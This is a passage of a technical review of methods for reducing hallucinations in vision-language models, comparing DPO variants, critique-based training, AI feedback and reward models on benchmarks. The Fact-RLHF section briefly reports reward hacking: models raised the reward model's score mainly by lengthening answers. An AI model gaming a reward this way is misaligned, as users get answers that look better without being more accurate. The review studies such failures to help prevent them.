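$$D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the reference probability of a response approaches zero while the trained model gives it a fixed positive probability, the fraction and the divergence both grow without limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can never learn a strictly off-policy response from this objective.

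Real models give every sequence of tokens some probability, so "never" is too strong. Raising a response's probability from one in a trillion to one in ten contributes about 2.5 to the divergence. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that lowers the objective by 0.25, which a large enough reward would outweigh.

The DPO loss can fall substantially while the preferred response remains very unlikely. In the earlier example about the hidden badge, the reference model abstained with a probability of 0.02. Suppose that probability is one in a trillion instead, and training multiplies it by a thousand while leaving the probability of the guess "It is a Toyota" unchanged. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss drops from 0.693 to about 0.41. That is lower than the 0.608 in the earlier example, where the probability of abstaining had reached 6%, yet the model would still abstain only once in a billion attempts. The factor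 that scales further updates has also fallen from 0.5 to 0.33, so training raises the probability of abstaining less strongly even though it is still very low.

Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in 200 responses that GPT-4V had heavily revised. They averaged the log probability over the tokens of each response, because any long response has a tiny total probability, even one that the model has just written. Standard DPO barely changed these averages, so training on the corrections had not made the model noticeably more likely to produce them.

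### Bringing the corrections within reach

Their remedy, OPA-DPO, adds a round of supervised training before DPO. LLaVA-1.5 first answers a set of prompts about images. GPT-4V then receives the image, the answer and a reference answer. GPT-4V scores each sentence from 1 to 4, classifies errors as failures of vision or of language, and corrects them with as few changes as possible. The team then uses LoRA to train the model for two epochs (passes through the data) to imitate the corrected and reference answers, which makes both on-policy. This model is the starting point and the reference model for DPO, which runs for four more epochs. The procedure uses 4,800 examples.

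The DPO stage has a loss with three parts. One prefers the repaired and reference answers to the original. A second prefers a correct answer alongside the real image to the same answer alongside a copy with 30% of its pixels masked, so the model gains by using the picture. The third is an anchor, which, apart from an adjustable offset set to zero, has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(y_w)\big)\right]$$

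where $h_\theta(y_w)$ is again the shift in the log probability of the better response. The anchor counters a weakness of standard DPO, whose loss can fall while the better response becomes less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the anchor term is 0.640 if the better response rises from 0.02 to 0.06, and 0.728 if it falls to 0.01.

The team also weighted sentences by the severity of their errors, with the stated aim of concentrating on the false ones. But the weights listed in the appendix run from 2.5 for a correct sentence to 1.0 for a totally wrong one. Either the list is reversed or the weighting does the opposite of what the team intended. Removing this weighting and a similar one for visual errors raised the 7-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate on AMBER only from 11.6% to 12.6%.

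The next table shows how each stage affected that model. Coverage is the share of objects in the image that the description mentions.

| Training | AMBER, responses with hallucination | AMBER, coverage | Object HalBench, responses with hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| DPO without the supervised stage | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Supervised stage only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
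| Both | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |

Adding the supervised stage to DPO halved the share of responses with hallucinations on AMBER. Coverage stayed almost the same, so the improvement doesn't come from mentioning fewer objects. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the share also fell, from 27.5% to 12.8%, although coverage was about two points lower.

This is good evidence that the combination works, but weaker evidence for the explanation. The version with both stages had more training on the corrections, so it might have done better even if off-policy data were no obstacle for DPO. If each stage removed a share of errors independently, the error rate on AMBER would be about 15% for the smaller model and 18.5% for the larger one. The actual rates were lower, at 11.6% and 12.8%, which suggests that the supervised stage did make DPO more effective. On Object HalBench, the larger model also did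 better than the equivalent estimate, but the smaller one did slightly worse. A stronger test would run the same DPO stage after supervised training on different correct answers.

The supervised stage also accounted for most of the change in the model. On the 200 revised responses, standard DPO shifted the smaller model by an average divergence of 0.039 per token. The supervised stage shifted it by 0.276, and both stages together by 0.371. Supervised training has no penalty for moving away from the reference model, so it can make a rare response likely more easily than DPO can. The lack of a penalty is also a risk, because it let imitation of GPT-4V make Yu and colleagues' model worse. The supervised stage may avoid this harm because the repairs are minimal.

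### More accurate or more cautious?

OPA-DPO made the models more cautious. On POPE's adversarial questions, the smaller model's precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, but its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. If half of these questions concern absent objects, the figures imply that the model's rate of answering "Yes" fell from 10% to 3% for absent objects and from 80% to 68% for visible ones. The corresponding $d'$, which measures how well the model distinguishes absent from visible objects, rises only from about 2.1 to 2.3, so most of the change on these questions comes from a greater tendency to answer "No".

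Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models avoid uncertain claims and omit some ambiguous details. How much they omit depends on the settings, and a lower hallucination rate can come with worse descriptions. When the team gave the masked-image part of the loss five times its usual weight, the smaller model's hallucination rate on AMBER fell further, to 9.3%, but its coverage dropped to 43.5%, and 20.8% of its descriptions ended in endless repetition of a word or sentence.

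The team also observed that OPA-DPO helped with false premises. One example asks for a description of a girl's outfit in a picture of a basketball. The original model and the version trained with standard DPO both made up an answer, while the fully trained OPA-DPO model recognised the false premise. The team presents only a few selected conversations and no success rate, so it is unclear how often this happens or whether the model also rejects valid questions.

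The quality of the corrections also limits this method. GPT-4V sometimes added false details of its own, and the model learns these as readily as the true ones during the supervised stage.

### Later tests of the on-policy argument

Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, accept the argument and extend it. They object that corrected answers come partly from outside the model, and that answers sampled from the model may depend more on language habits than on the image. In their method, ViPSy, the model writes all the candidate answers itself, using a list of objects that another model has checked against the photograph. A judge then picks the best and worst candidates for DPO. The model doesn't get the list during DPO, so it has to learn to answer without it.

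In a comparison of many methods on the same base models, 13.7% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses on AMBER contained a hallucination after OPA-DPO and 9.6% after ViPSy. On Object HalBench, the rates were 8.6% and 4.0%. HA-DPO, an older method that uses corrections without aligning them first, did much worse, at 30.9% on AMBER and 39.0% on Object HalBench. If ViPSy's advantage holds, corrected answers may not be necessary when the model can produce good ones with a little help.

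The results for HSA-DPO are harder to reconcile with the argument. Yang and colleagues class it among the methods whose corrected answers are off-policy, yet for LLaVA-1.5-13B they report an AMBER hallucination rate of 13.4% with HSA-DPO, close to the 12.8% with OPA-DPO. Nam and Jeong report a lower rate for OPA-DPO on AMBER (9.4% against 12.2%) but a lower rate for HSA-DPO on Object HalBench (5.0% against 6.0%). HSA-DPO used more examples, 8,000 against 4,800. DPO can evidently learn from at least some corrections without the extra on-policy stage, and the main benefit of that stage may be that it reduces the amount of data needed.

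Rankings of methods within one paper are safer to use than figures from different papers. For example, OPA-DPO's rate on Object HalBench is 13.0% in Yang and colleagues' tests and 8.6% in Nam and Jeong's, although both used a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

### Training on written critiques

A corrected answer shows the model what to say but does not state what was wrong. In *DRESS*, Chen, Sikka and colleagues (2024) trained a model on explanations of what was wrong with its answers. They first had the model answer questions about photographs. GPT-4 then rated each answer from 1 to 4, wrote a critique of five to seven words, and suggested an improvement. GPT-4 did not see the photographs and relied on their captions and the positions of labelled objects.

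The score and the critique become part of the prompt. With $n_j$ for the score of the $j$th answer, $c_j$ for its critique and $s_j$ for the suggestion, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log P\big(r_j \mid v, x, n_j, c_j, \{r_k,n_k,c_k,s_k\}_{k<j}\big)\right]$$

where $v$ is the image, $x$ the question and $r_j$ the answer. The last group of symbols contains the earlier answers to the same question, with their feedback. To keep what the model learned in pre-training, Chen and colleagues add the loss from ordinary captioning.

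In the garage example, the model might learn to produce "It is a Toyota" after the word "bad" and a critique such as "names a maker without evidence", and to produce "The photo does not show who made it" after "excellent". It can then learn from poor answers without becoming more likely to give them by default. When someone uses the model, the system adds "excellent" and "Nice response" to every prompt, so the model should produce the kind of answer that earned high marks.

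The team also trained the model to revise its answers. When an answer scored low, they gave the model GPT-4's suggestion and had it try again. The final answer in each series was the reference answer from the LLaVA data. This should teach the model to use advice within a conversation. For a first answer, though, it needs only the added words, without critique or revision.

In a test of image captions, DRESS had a per-instance CHAIR score of 2.34% and a per-sentence score of 3.30%, slightly better than InstructBLIP's 2.38% and 3.45%. With a second instruction, DRESS scored 4.74% and 9.84%, against 5.16% and 14.48% for InstructBLIP. BLIP-2 did better than both on the second instruction, with 2.75% and 3.50%, though perhaps because it generated less text. On LLaVA-Bench, DRESS had the highest helpfulness score of the seven models, 26.45, but its accuracy score of 20.12 was slightly below InstructBLIP's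 21.00.

DRESS also differs from these models in its components and its other training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques. The approach counts the LLaVA reference answers as excellent despite their weaknesses, so asking the model for an excellent answer may encourage it to add details it can't see.

### Does self-correction need a second look?

In *Volcano*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) trained a model to answer a question, critique its answer, revise it using the critique, and then choose the better of the two versions. If the model chooses the revision, it repeats the process, up to three times. Otherwise it stops.

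To make the training data, Lee and colleagues collected answers from an older model, LLaVA-SFT+. GPT-3.5 wrote a critique of each answer, using a text description of the image and a reference answer. The researchers then trained Volcano to write the critique and, given the critique, to produce the reference answer as the revision. They used LLaVA-1.5 as the base model and added its instruction data to the training data.

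The team tested whether the benefit depends on going through the loop. The table gives results on MMHal-Bench, where a higher score is better.

| Version (7 billion parameters) | Answers with hallucination | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 55% | 2.42 |
| Volcano, first answer only | 52% | 2.45 |
| Volcano, revised without the decision step | 56% | 2.33 |
| Volcano, full loop | 49% | 2.60 |

Half of the reduction remains when Volcano gives only its first answer. Lee and colleagues conclude that training on critiques and revisions is useful in itself. But MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so each percentage point is about one question, and the first answers show a net improvement on at most three. The added instruction data could also have contributed. It is safer to conclude that any lasting benefit is small.

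When Volcano revised its answers without the decision step, they became worse than its first attempts. The revisions must therefore have introduced about as many errors as they removed, or more, and the full loop helped because the model could reject bad revisions. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model can recognise a correct answer more easily than it can produce one. Preference training relies on a similar difference when a model judges its own answers.

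Further rounds lowered the hallucination rate only slightly, from 51% with one round to 50% with two and 49% with three. The full loop took an average of 5.8 seconds per answer, compared with 2.7 for LLaVA-1.5. On POPE, which gives a steadier result because it has 9,000 questions, the full loop raised accuracy from 86.1% to 88.2%.

Lee and colleagues found that the model attended more strongly to the image while writing critiques than while writing first answers, which may explain why a second look helps even though the image and the model are the same. In one case, the model first called a silver pot red, apparently because of the berries in it. While writing the critique, it attended to the whole pot and got the colour right. However, they averaged the attention only over cases in which the revision improved the answer. We would need the same measurement for failed revisions to know whether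 stronger attention explains the improvement.

Volcano's training also doesn't match its use, because it learned to criticise the mistakes of LLaVA-SFT+ but has to criticise its own. When the team trained LLaVA-SFT+ on the critiques, its hallucination rate fell from 67% to 59%, slightly more than the six-point drop for LLaVA-1.5. That fits the on-policy argument, but a difference of two questions is weak evidence.

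### Correcting an error before it spreads

Trained self-revision is not a common remedy. In their 2026 overview of methods, Guo and colleagues list only one, Volcano, whose aim is iterative self-revision. They also describe two newer methods that use correction differently.

Antidote deals with questions that contain false premises. It rewrites them to include facts the model needs, which guides the model to correct itself and reject the premise. This task is narrower than reviewing any finished answer, and the added facts make it clearer what the model should notice.

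SENTINEL trains a model to avoid the first false sentence in a description, because one error makes others more likely. If the model invents a dog in the second sentence, it is more likely to add a leash in the third, since it generates each sentence partly from the text it has already written. SENTINEL checks sentences with object detectors and builds preference pairs from them for training. Volcano would have to find both errors after writing them, while a model trained with SENTINEL needs no revision step when it answers a user.

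In Nam and Jeong's tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, SENTINEL and OPA-DPO had almost the same hallucination rate on AMBER (13.6% and 13.7%), but SENTINEL did better on Object HalBench (5.3% against 8.6%). On the 13-billion-parameter version, SENTINEL again did better on Object HalBench (3.3% against 6.0%) but did worse on AMBER (11.9% against 9.4%). Stopping errors early seems to work about as well as repairing whole answers, and it doesn't require human annotators or GPT-4V to write the repairs.

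## Can AI-made feedback replace human corrections?

An annotator correcting an answer by hand has to check every sentence against the picture, and the corrections fit only the mistakes of the model that wrote the answer. Researchers have therefore had AI models write one or both of the answers in a preference pair, or choose between two answers. The best of these methods remove more than half of the errors in LLaVA-1.5's image descriptions. In one close comparison, AI feedback did almost as well as human corrections. However, AI feedback also passes on the labelling model's mistakes, and the gains are much smaller on newer models.

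### Human comparisons and a reward model with captions

An early alternative to having people correct answers was to have them compare answers. To train LLaVA-RLHF, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) collected 10,000 comparisons for \$3,000, or 30 cents each (*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*). An instruction-tuned vision-language model wrote the answers. Crowdworkers chose the one with fewer hallucinations, and considered helpfulness only if neither answer had any.

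The team used the comparisons to train a reward model $r$, which gives an answer a single score. With $v$ for the image, $x$ for the question, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ for the better and worse answers, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(v,x,y_w)-r(v,x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The loss falls as the gap between the two scores grows. The trained model then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

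The weak point is the reward model's ability to interpret images. It starts as a copy of an instruction-tuned vision-language model, so it may not detect that there is no dog in the garage, and an answer that invents one can earn a high score. Training that raises the score without improving the answers is known as reward hacking. In Sun and colleagues' early experiments, it mostly made answers longer.

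The remedy, Fact-RLHF, gives the reward model facts about the image along with the answer. For ordinary photographs, these are five captions written by people. For some multiple-choice questions, they are written explanations of the right choice. The vision-language model being trained never receives these facts. The captions make it easier for the reward model to detect an error such as an answer that mentions a dog when no caption does. Fact-RLHF also deducts points for length and for wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

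Captions can only expose errors about things people thought worth mentioning. Five captions of the garage photograph would probably include the car and the luggage but not the badge, so they wouldn't help the reward model catch an invented car maker.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. MMBench tests general ability with multiple-choice questions, and higher scores are better in every column.

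| Training | Reward model | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | – | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7B | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13B | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

A larger reward model made the answers score much better on LLaVA-Bench, a measure of general conversational quality, but did not reduce hallucination. Only Fact-RLHF improved the MMHal-Bench score. We can't tell how much of that improvement came from the captions, because the length penalty may also have helped. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can do well on MMHal-Bench. Adding human-labelled instruction datasets to LLaVA's training contributed at least as much, raising the score from 1.3 to 1.8 before any reinforcement learning.

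One of their examples also shows how crude the notion of a "less hallucinated" answer can be. The question asks for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the motorcycle is parked and has no rider. LLaVA-RLHF replied that the image did not give enough information and that the rider could be a man or a woman. This reply avoids guessing the gender but still assumes that there is a rider.

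### Correcting a wrong answer or spoiling a right one

A language model can correct image descriptions in place of a human annotator if it has a detailed enough account of the image. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced HA-DPO, which uses 2,000 images from Visual Genome. A vision-language model describes each image in detail. GPT-4 then checks the description for hallucinations against all of the image's annotations and writes a corrected version. The original and corrected descriptions form a preference pair for DPO.

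At first, only the corrected descriptions were in GPT-4's style, so the model could lower its loss by learning that style. As training went on, it lost its fluency and ended up repeating the same word or sentence. Zhao and colleagues trace this to the DPO update. If the two texts differ in nearly every phrase, style accounts for most of the update and a single wrong colour for very little.

They solved the problem by having GPT-4 rewrite both descriptions, keeping the errors in one and the corrections in the other. Rewriting three times also gave them about three times as many examples. However, both rewritten texts are likely to be off-policy, a problem that OPA-DPO later addressed.

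Zhao and colleagues report that HA-DPO raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE from 51.13% to 86.13%. A model that always answered "Yes" would score about as well as MiniGPT-4 did before training, so some of this gain may come from correcting a bias towards "Yes". The effect on LLaVA-1.5 was much smaller. As in LRV-Instruction, the labelling model, GPT-4, works only from annotations, so it may delete a true detail that no annotator recorded.

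Another way to make a rejected answer is to add errors to a good one. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) did this in its POVID method. It took 17,000 examples from LLaVA's instruction data and used the existing answers as the preferred ones. GPT-4V then made the rejected answers by adding plausible errors. It invented objects that often appear with those in the picture, and changed attributes and relationships. For a picture of two men sitting in a small boat, it added fishing poles to the answer.

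Errors that GPT-4V invents may differ from those the model being trained would make. A second stage therefore adds noise to the image during training, so that the model relies more on common word patterns. For instance, after "there are a knife and", a moderately noisy image can make "fork" more likely than "plate", even though the original image shows a plate. With too much noise, "pixel" becomes the most likely word.

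To build the rejected answer, the training program goes through the correct answer one position at a time. At each position it gives the model the correct text so far and the noisy image, and records the most likely next token. The result matches the correct answer except where the noise changed the prediction. Writing $h_\theta$ again for the shift in log probability from the reference model, the loss is

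$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POVID}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,h_\theta(y_w\mid v) - \beta_1 h_\theta(y_t\mid v) - \beta_2 h_\theta(y_n\mid \tilde v)\big)\right]$$

Here $y_t$ is the answer that GPT-4V corrupted, $y_n$ is the answer from the noisy image $\tilde v$, and $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ weight the three terms. The model generates a new $y_n$ throughout training, so these examples reflect its current mistakes.

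POVID needs no new human labels, and its main expense is 17,000 calls to GPT-4V. But it relies on its 17,000 preferred answers being true, because it trains the model to prefer any errors they contain. Sun and colleagues warn that some of LLaVA's machine-written answers do not match their pictures and are hard to filter out automatically. For reinforcement learning, they used only the first question of each LLaVA conversation, to keep errors in earlier answers out of the prompt.

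Zhou and colleagues report that POVID improves on other preference methods by 12.4% on average. Independent results vary widely. In Nam and Jeong's tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, POVID lowered the share of Object HalBench responses with an invented object from 51.3% to 31.6%. A 2025 comparison on the same model and benchmark lists a smaller drop, from 53.6% to 48.1%. The difference between these two results is larger than many of the gaps between methods.

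### Scoring whole answers or checking single claims

An AI model can also compare answers without editing them. VLFeedback uses a stronger model to score whole answers. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, training LLaVA-1.5-7B on these scores lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 66.8% to 56.3% and raised the MMHal-Bench score from 2.42 to 2.62, but lowered the POPE score from 85.9 to 83.7.

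They object that both answers in such a pair may be wrong, in which case the model learns to prefer the less wrong one without seeing a correct one. A score for a whole answer also combines truthfulness with everything else the judge rewards. Sun and colleagues note that automatic judges, like people, may favour longer answers, which tend to contain more hallucinations. An extra point for detail could therefore cancel out the point deducted for mentioning a dog that isn't in the image.

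RLAIF-V uses open models as judges and has them check each answer claim by claim. If an answer says that the car is black, that a man is lifting a suitcase, and that a dog is watching him, the judge only has to decide whether each claim is true, which should be easier than grading the whole paragraph. Open models also avoid the fees of a closed one, though an answer with 20 claims needs 20 checks. The vision-language model writes the competing answers itself, so both are close to what it would normally produce.

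AI-made feedback worked very well for descriptions. In Nam and Jeong's tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, RLAIF-V lowered the share of responses with an invented object on Object HalBench from 51.3% to 8.6%, and the share with a hallucination on AMBER from 36.8% to 15.8%. OPA-DPO, which uses corrections from GPT-4V, had similar rates.

The same model got worse at answering questions. Its accuracy fell from 46.8% to 35.1% on HallusionBench and from 61.9% to 42.4% on CV-Bench, a test of visual perception. These large drops may be partly due to answers in the wrong format, since accuracy on MMStar, another general test, rose slightly. Still, a user who wanted answers rather than descriptions might be better off with the model before this training. Claim-by-claim checks also can't correct a weakness that the judge shares with the model. If neither can read the badge, the judge may approve "Toyota" because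 it looks plausible.

### Choosing which errors to show

Most of these methods use whatever errors turn up. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents HDPO, which instead deliberately provokes three kinds of error. LLaVA-1.5 writes the rejected answers. The preferred answers are mostly detailed GPT-4V captions from an existing collection, along with some of the corrected descriptions from HA-DPO.

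For the first kind of error, the program hides the parts of the image that matter most to the model, keeping only the 500 image vectors that receive the least attention, and the model describes the picture from those. For the second, it cuts the last two sentences from a long, accurate caption and has the model continue, adding a hint so that the model doesn't stop. It repeats this three times, because errors become more frequent as a description grows. For the third, GPT-4o-mini writes a statement that contradicts the image, and the program puts this before the question. The model often answers in line with the statement, and this wrong answer becomes the rejected answer.

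The finished set has about 22,000 pairs, and training the 7-billion-parameter model takes three hours on eight A800 processors. The table shows how the results change with the kinds of pairs included. The last column is an F1 score on AMBER's yes/no questions.

| Pairs used in training | Descriptions with an invented object | AMBER, yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 74.5 |
| Contradicting statements | 51.2% | 78.1 |
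| Contradicting statements and long continuations | 28.4% | 78.9 |
| All three kinds | 16.6% | 84.1 |

Pairs with contradicting statements did not improve ordinary descriptions, but they seem to help when the prompt is misleading, which is what they were meant for. When a false statement came before the question, 85.1% of the original model's descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 52.0% after the full training. Each step in the table also adds data, going from 6,000 pairs to 12,000 to 22,000, and Fu and colleagues found that more data generally helps. The table therefore doesn't show how much each kind of error contributes.

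GPT-4V's captions are a weak point in HDPO as well, because HDPO teaches the model to prefer them and GPT-4V made many errors in the human evaluation for RLHF-V. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no specific way to control the quality of their data.

In 2026, Xu extended the idea of chosen errors with a two-stage method for training a model built on a 70-billion-parameter language model. The first stage is supervised training on a large, varied set of fairly simple tasks, such as naming objects and reading text. The second uses DPO on a much smaller set of harder examples adapted from the first, including questions involving partly hidden objects, relative positions and false premises. Each rejected answer adds a subtle hallucination to the correct answer while changing it as little as possible.

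Near misses have the same advantage as minimal corrections, since the model can't tell the two answers apart by length or tone. The first stage matters because a pair of answers that differ only in where a cup stands teaches little to a model that can't find the cup. Xu reports fewer hallucinations, more informative answers, and better-grounded responses than those of several proprietary models. The comparison with proprietary models was qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often the model would do better. The design also changes the order of training, the difficulty of the questions and the type of rejected answer at the same time.

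### When preference training ignores the image

All of these pairs compare two texts for one image, and a model can learn to prefer the better text without looking at the picture. For example, if corrections often change a car's color from "red" to "black", the model can lower its loss by making "black" more likely for every car. To address this problem, mDPO (2024) adds comparisons between images to the usual comparisons between texts.

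Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, illustrate the problem with a model trained only on text preferences. Its performance differed by only 9% between 100 images and heavily degraded copies of them. A model that still gives the right answer when the picture is ruined can't be relying on the picture much. The model's attention was also mainly on the area around the object it was asked about. Running the same test before preference training would show how much of this came from the training.

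Their method, MFPO, adds a loss in which the text stays the same and the image changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(y_w\mid v) - \beta\,h_\theta(y_w\mid v')\big)\right]$$

Here $v$ is the original image and $v'$ is a damaged copy. The loss falls only if training makes the answer depend on the image. If training makes "black" three times as likely with both images, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at 0.693. If it does so only with the original image, the loss falls to 0.640 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

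The model could also lower this loss by making the correct answer less likely with the damaged image, without improving its performance on the real image. MFPO therefore includes a third loss that penalises a fall in the preferred answer's reward. This has much the same purpose as the anchor in OPA-DPO.

How the image is damaged matters. Jiang and colleagues use a program to rank the words of an answer by importance, then use a segmentation model (one that outlines objects) to find the matching image regions, and add noise only there. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

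| Training | Object HalBench, responses with an invented object | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 2.07 |
| Text comparisons only | 21.9% | 2.46 |
| Image comparisons only | 24.4% | 2.34 |
| Both, noise over the whole image | 21.7% | 2.56 |
| Both, noise over a random 20% | 16.5% | 2.45 |
| Both, noise over key regions | 13.4% | 2.69 |

The image comparisons made almost no difference on Object HalBench when noise covered the whole image. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model quickly learns to recognise such images. Black images had a similar effect in TIDE. Noise in random regions gave most of the gain on Object HalBench but none on MMHal-Bench, and finding the right regions helped on both.

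With the same base model and training data, 29.3% of responses contained an invented object after mDPO, compared with 13.4% after MFPO. The image loss accounts for only part of MFPO's lead, since MFPO also trains on easy examples before hard ones. Without this ordering, its rate was 16.0%. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model are more reliable than those for the larger one, because the paper lists identical AMBER figures for both before training, which looks like a copying error.

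MFPO still relies on human labour, because its text pairs are the human corrections from RLHF-V. When Jiang and colleagues replaced these corrections with Silkie's preference data, which an AI model had scored, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose only from 13.4% to 14.7%, and the MMHal-Bench score was almost the same (2.67 against 2.69). The same change raised mDPO's hallucination rate from 29.3% to 35.7%. The two datasets also differ in ways other than who judged the answers, but the choice between these two methods mattered far more than the choice of data.

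Human feedback is not always better than AI feedback. In the same paper's LLaVA-Bench results, LLaVA-1.5's score for image descriptions fell from 53.4 to 43.3 after training on human preferences and to 49.3 after training on VLFeedback, but rose to 56.1 after training on RLHF-V's human corrections. The form of the feedback seems to have mattered more here than its source.

### Ranking a model's own answers

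Nam and Jeong's method, ViPSy, combines AI judgement with answers that the model writes itself. To build the list of objects that guides those answers, LLaVA-1.5 first writes eight captions for a photograph, and an image generator draws a new picture from each one. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then notes the objects that each picture shares with the photograph and merges its notes into one list. If a caption mentions a dog that isn't in the photograph, the dog will appear only in the generated picture, so it should not reach the list.

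LLaVA-1.5 then writes eight descriptions for the larger model to choose from. In total, each pair takes eight drawings and ten calls to the larger model, or about 56,000 drawings and 70,000 calls for the full set of 7,000 pairs. The method therefore saves human labour but uses a lot of computation.

Nam and Jeong average five error rates from Object HalBench and AMBER to compare versions of the method on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

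| Version | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.24% |
| Own answers, no list of objects | 7.14% |
| Own answers, list from cropped copies of the photograph | 4.76% |
| Own answers, list from generated images | 3.72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B's answers, same list | 11.22% |
| GPT-5 mini's answers, same list | 15.64% |

The simplest part, having a strong judge rank the model's own answers without any list, achieves 84% of the full reduction. The generated images add only about one percentage point over cropped copies of the photograph, which take almost no effort to make.

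The last two rows are good evidence for the on-policy argument. Training on answers from GPT-5 mini, a far better model than LLaVA-1.5, left four times as many errors as training on LLaVA-1.5's own answers. For this purpose, a stronger model is more useful for judging answers than for writing them.

Two other judges, Qwen3-VL-30B and GPT-5 mini, agreed with Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 98.4% and 95.8% of the choices. Nam and Jeong conclude that the choices don't depend much on which judge is used. The agreement suggests that the choices don't just reflect one model's quirks, but all three judges could still make the same mistakes. Nam and Jeong acknowledge that the pairs may contain errors from both the judge and the image generator, and that the lists deal mainly with objects.

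In a comparison published in June 2026, ViPSy had the lowest error rates on AMBER and Object HalBench. But the comparison used LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023 and leaves a lot of room for improvement. The average error rate fell by a relative 14% to 24% on newer models, compared with 85% on LLaVA-1.5-7B: from 9.48% to 8.16% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 8.66% to 6.78% for InternVL3.5-8B, and from 11.52% to 8.70% for Kimi-VL-A3B.

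### Fewer errors or fewer details?

A model can also avoid errors by leaving things out, which AMBER's coverage score partly checks. Fu and colleagues list this score for several methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. SeVa treats the model's ordinary answers as preferred and answers generated from noisy images as rejected. BPO uses noisy images and injected errors, with nearly 180,000 examples. CSR has the model reward its own answers.

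| Method | Descriptions with a hallucination | Mentioned objects that are invented | Coverage | Yes/no questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 7.6% | 51.8% | 74.5 |
| HA-DPO | 29.9% | 6.4% | 49.7% | 78.2 |
| SeVa | 35.6% | 7.4% | 53.4% | 84.1 |
| BPO | 33.5% | 5.0% | 58.8% | 84.5 |
| CSR | 16.9% | 3.8% | 45.0% | 76.0 |
| HDPO | 15.8% | 3.3% | 50.2% | 84.1 |

CSR and HDPO have nearly the same error rates, but CSR's descriptions leave out more. CSR's coverage fell by 6.8 points and its score on yes/no questions barely improved, so much of its gain may come from caution. HDPO lost only 1.6 points of coverage and improved by almost ten points on the yes/no questions, although its training data contained only descriptions. The objects it removed must therefore have been mostly invented.

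BPO looks poor if we count descriptions with at least one error, but much better if we measure the share of mentioned objects that are invented. It mentions more objects, so each description has more chances to go wrong. When Fu and colleagues asked for 800-word descriptions, BPO lowered the share of mentioned objects that were invented from 9.0% to 6.4%, but raised the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 45.1% to 55.3%. Coverage rose from 54.4% to 65.1%. BPO might therefore suit someone who needs a full inventory of a room better than someone who will act on every sentence. In the same test, HDPO left coverage almost unchanged at 54.7% and cut the share of descriptions with a hallucination to 21.4%.

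Reducing hallucinations doesn't always make descriptions less complete. MFPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage from 51.0% to 55.7% and lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 36.4% to 22.5%. The newer LLaVA-1.6-7B started with fuller descriptions, and MFPO lowered its coverage from 61.7% to 58.8% and its hallucination rate from 50.2% to 18.7%.

Nam and Jeong's main comparison has no coverage figures, so it doesn't show whether ViPSy's descriptions became less complete. ViPSy's accuracy on MMVP, a test of visual details, did rise from 23.3% to 30.6%, which a model couldn't achieve just by writing less. Coverage also counts only objects, so a description could lose every colour, number and position and keep the same score. In the garage photograph, a model that used to invent the car's maker might now call it just "a car". That removes a false statement without lowering coverage,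 but doesn't tell the user that the badge is hidden.

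## How is a model taught to say that it does not know?

A model can describe the garage photograph without mentioning who made the car, but if a user asks, it has to name a company or say that it doesn't know. The right choice depends on what that particular model can see and what it knows. Researchers therefore estimate each model's knowledge boundary, usually by asking it each question several times and checking how often it is right. They then write training examples that teach it to abstain from the questions it tends to get wrong. This method comes from work on text-only models. It makes models abstain far more often, but it also makes them withhold many correct answers, especially when the training is purely supervised.

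### The recipe from text-only models

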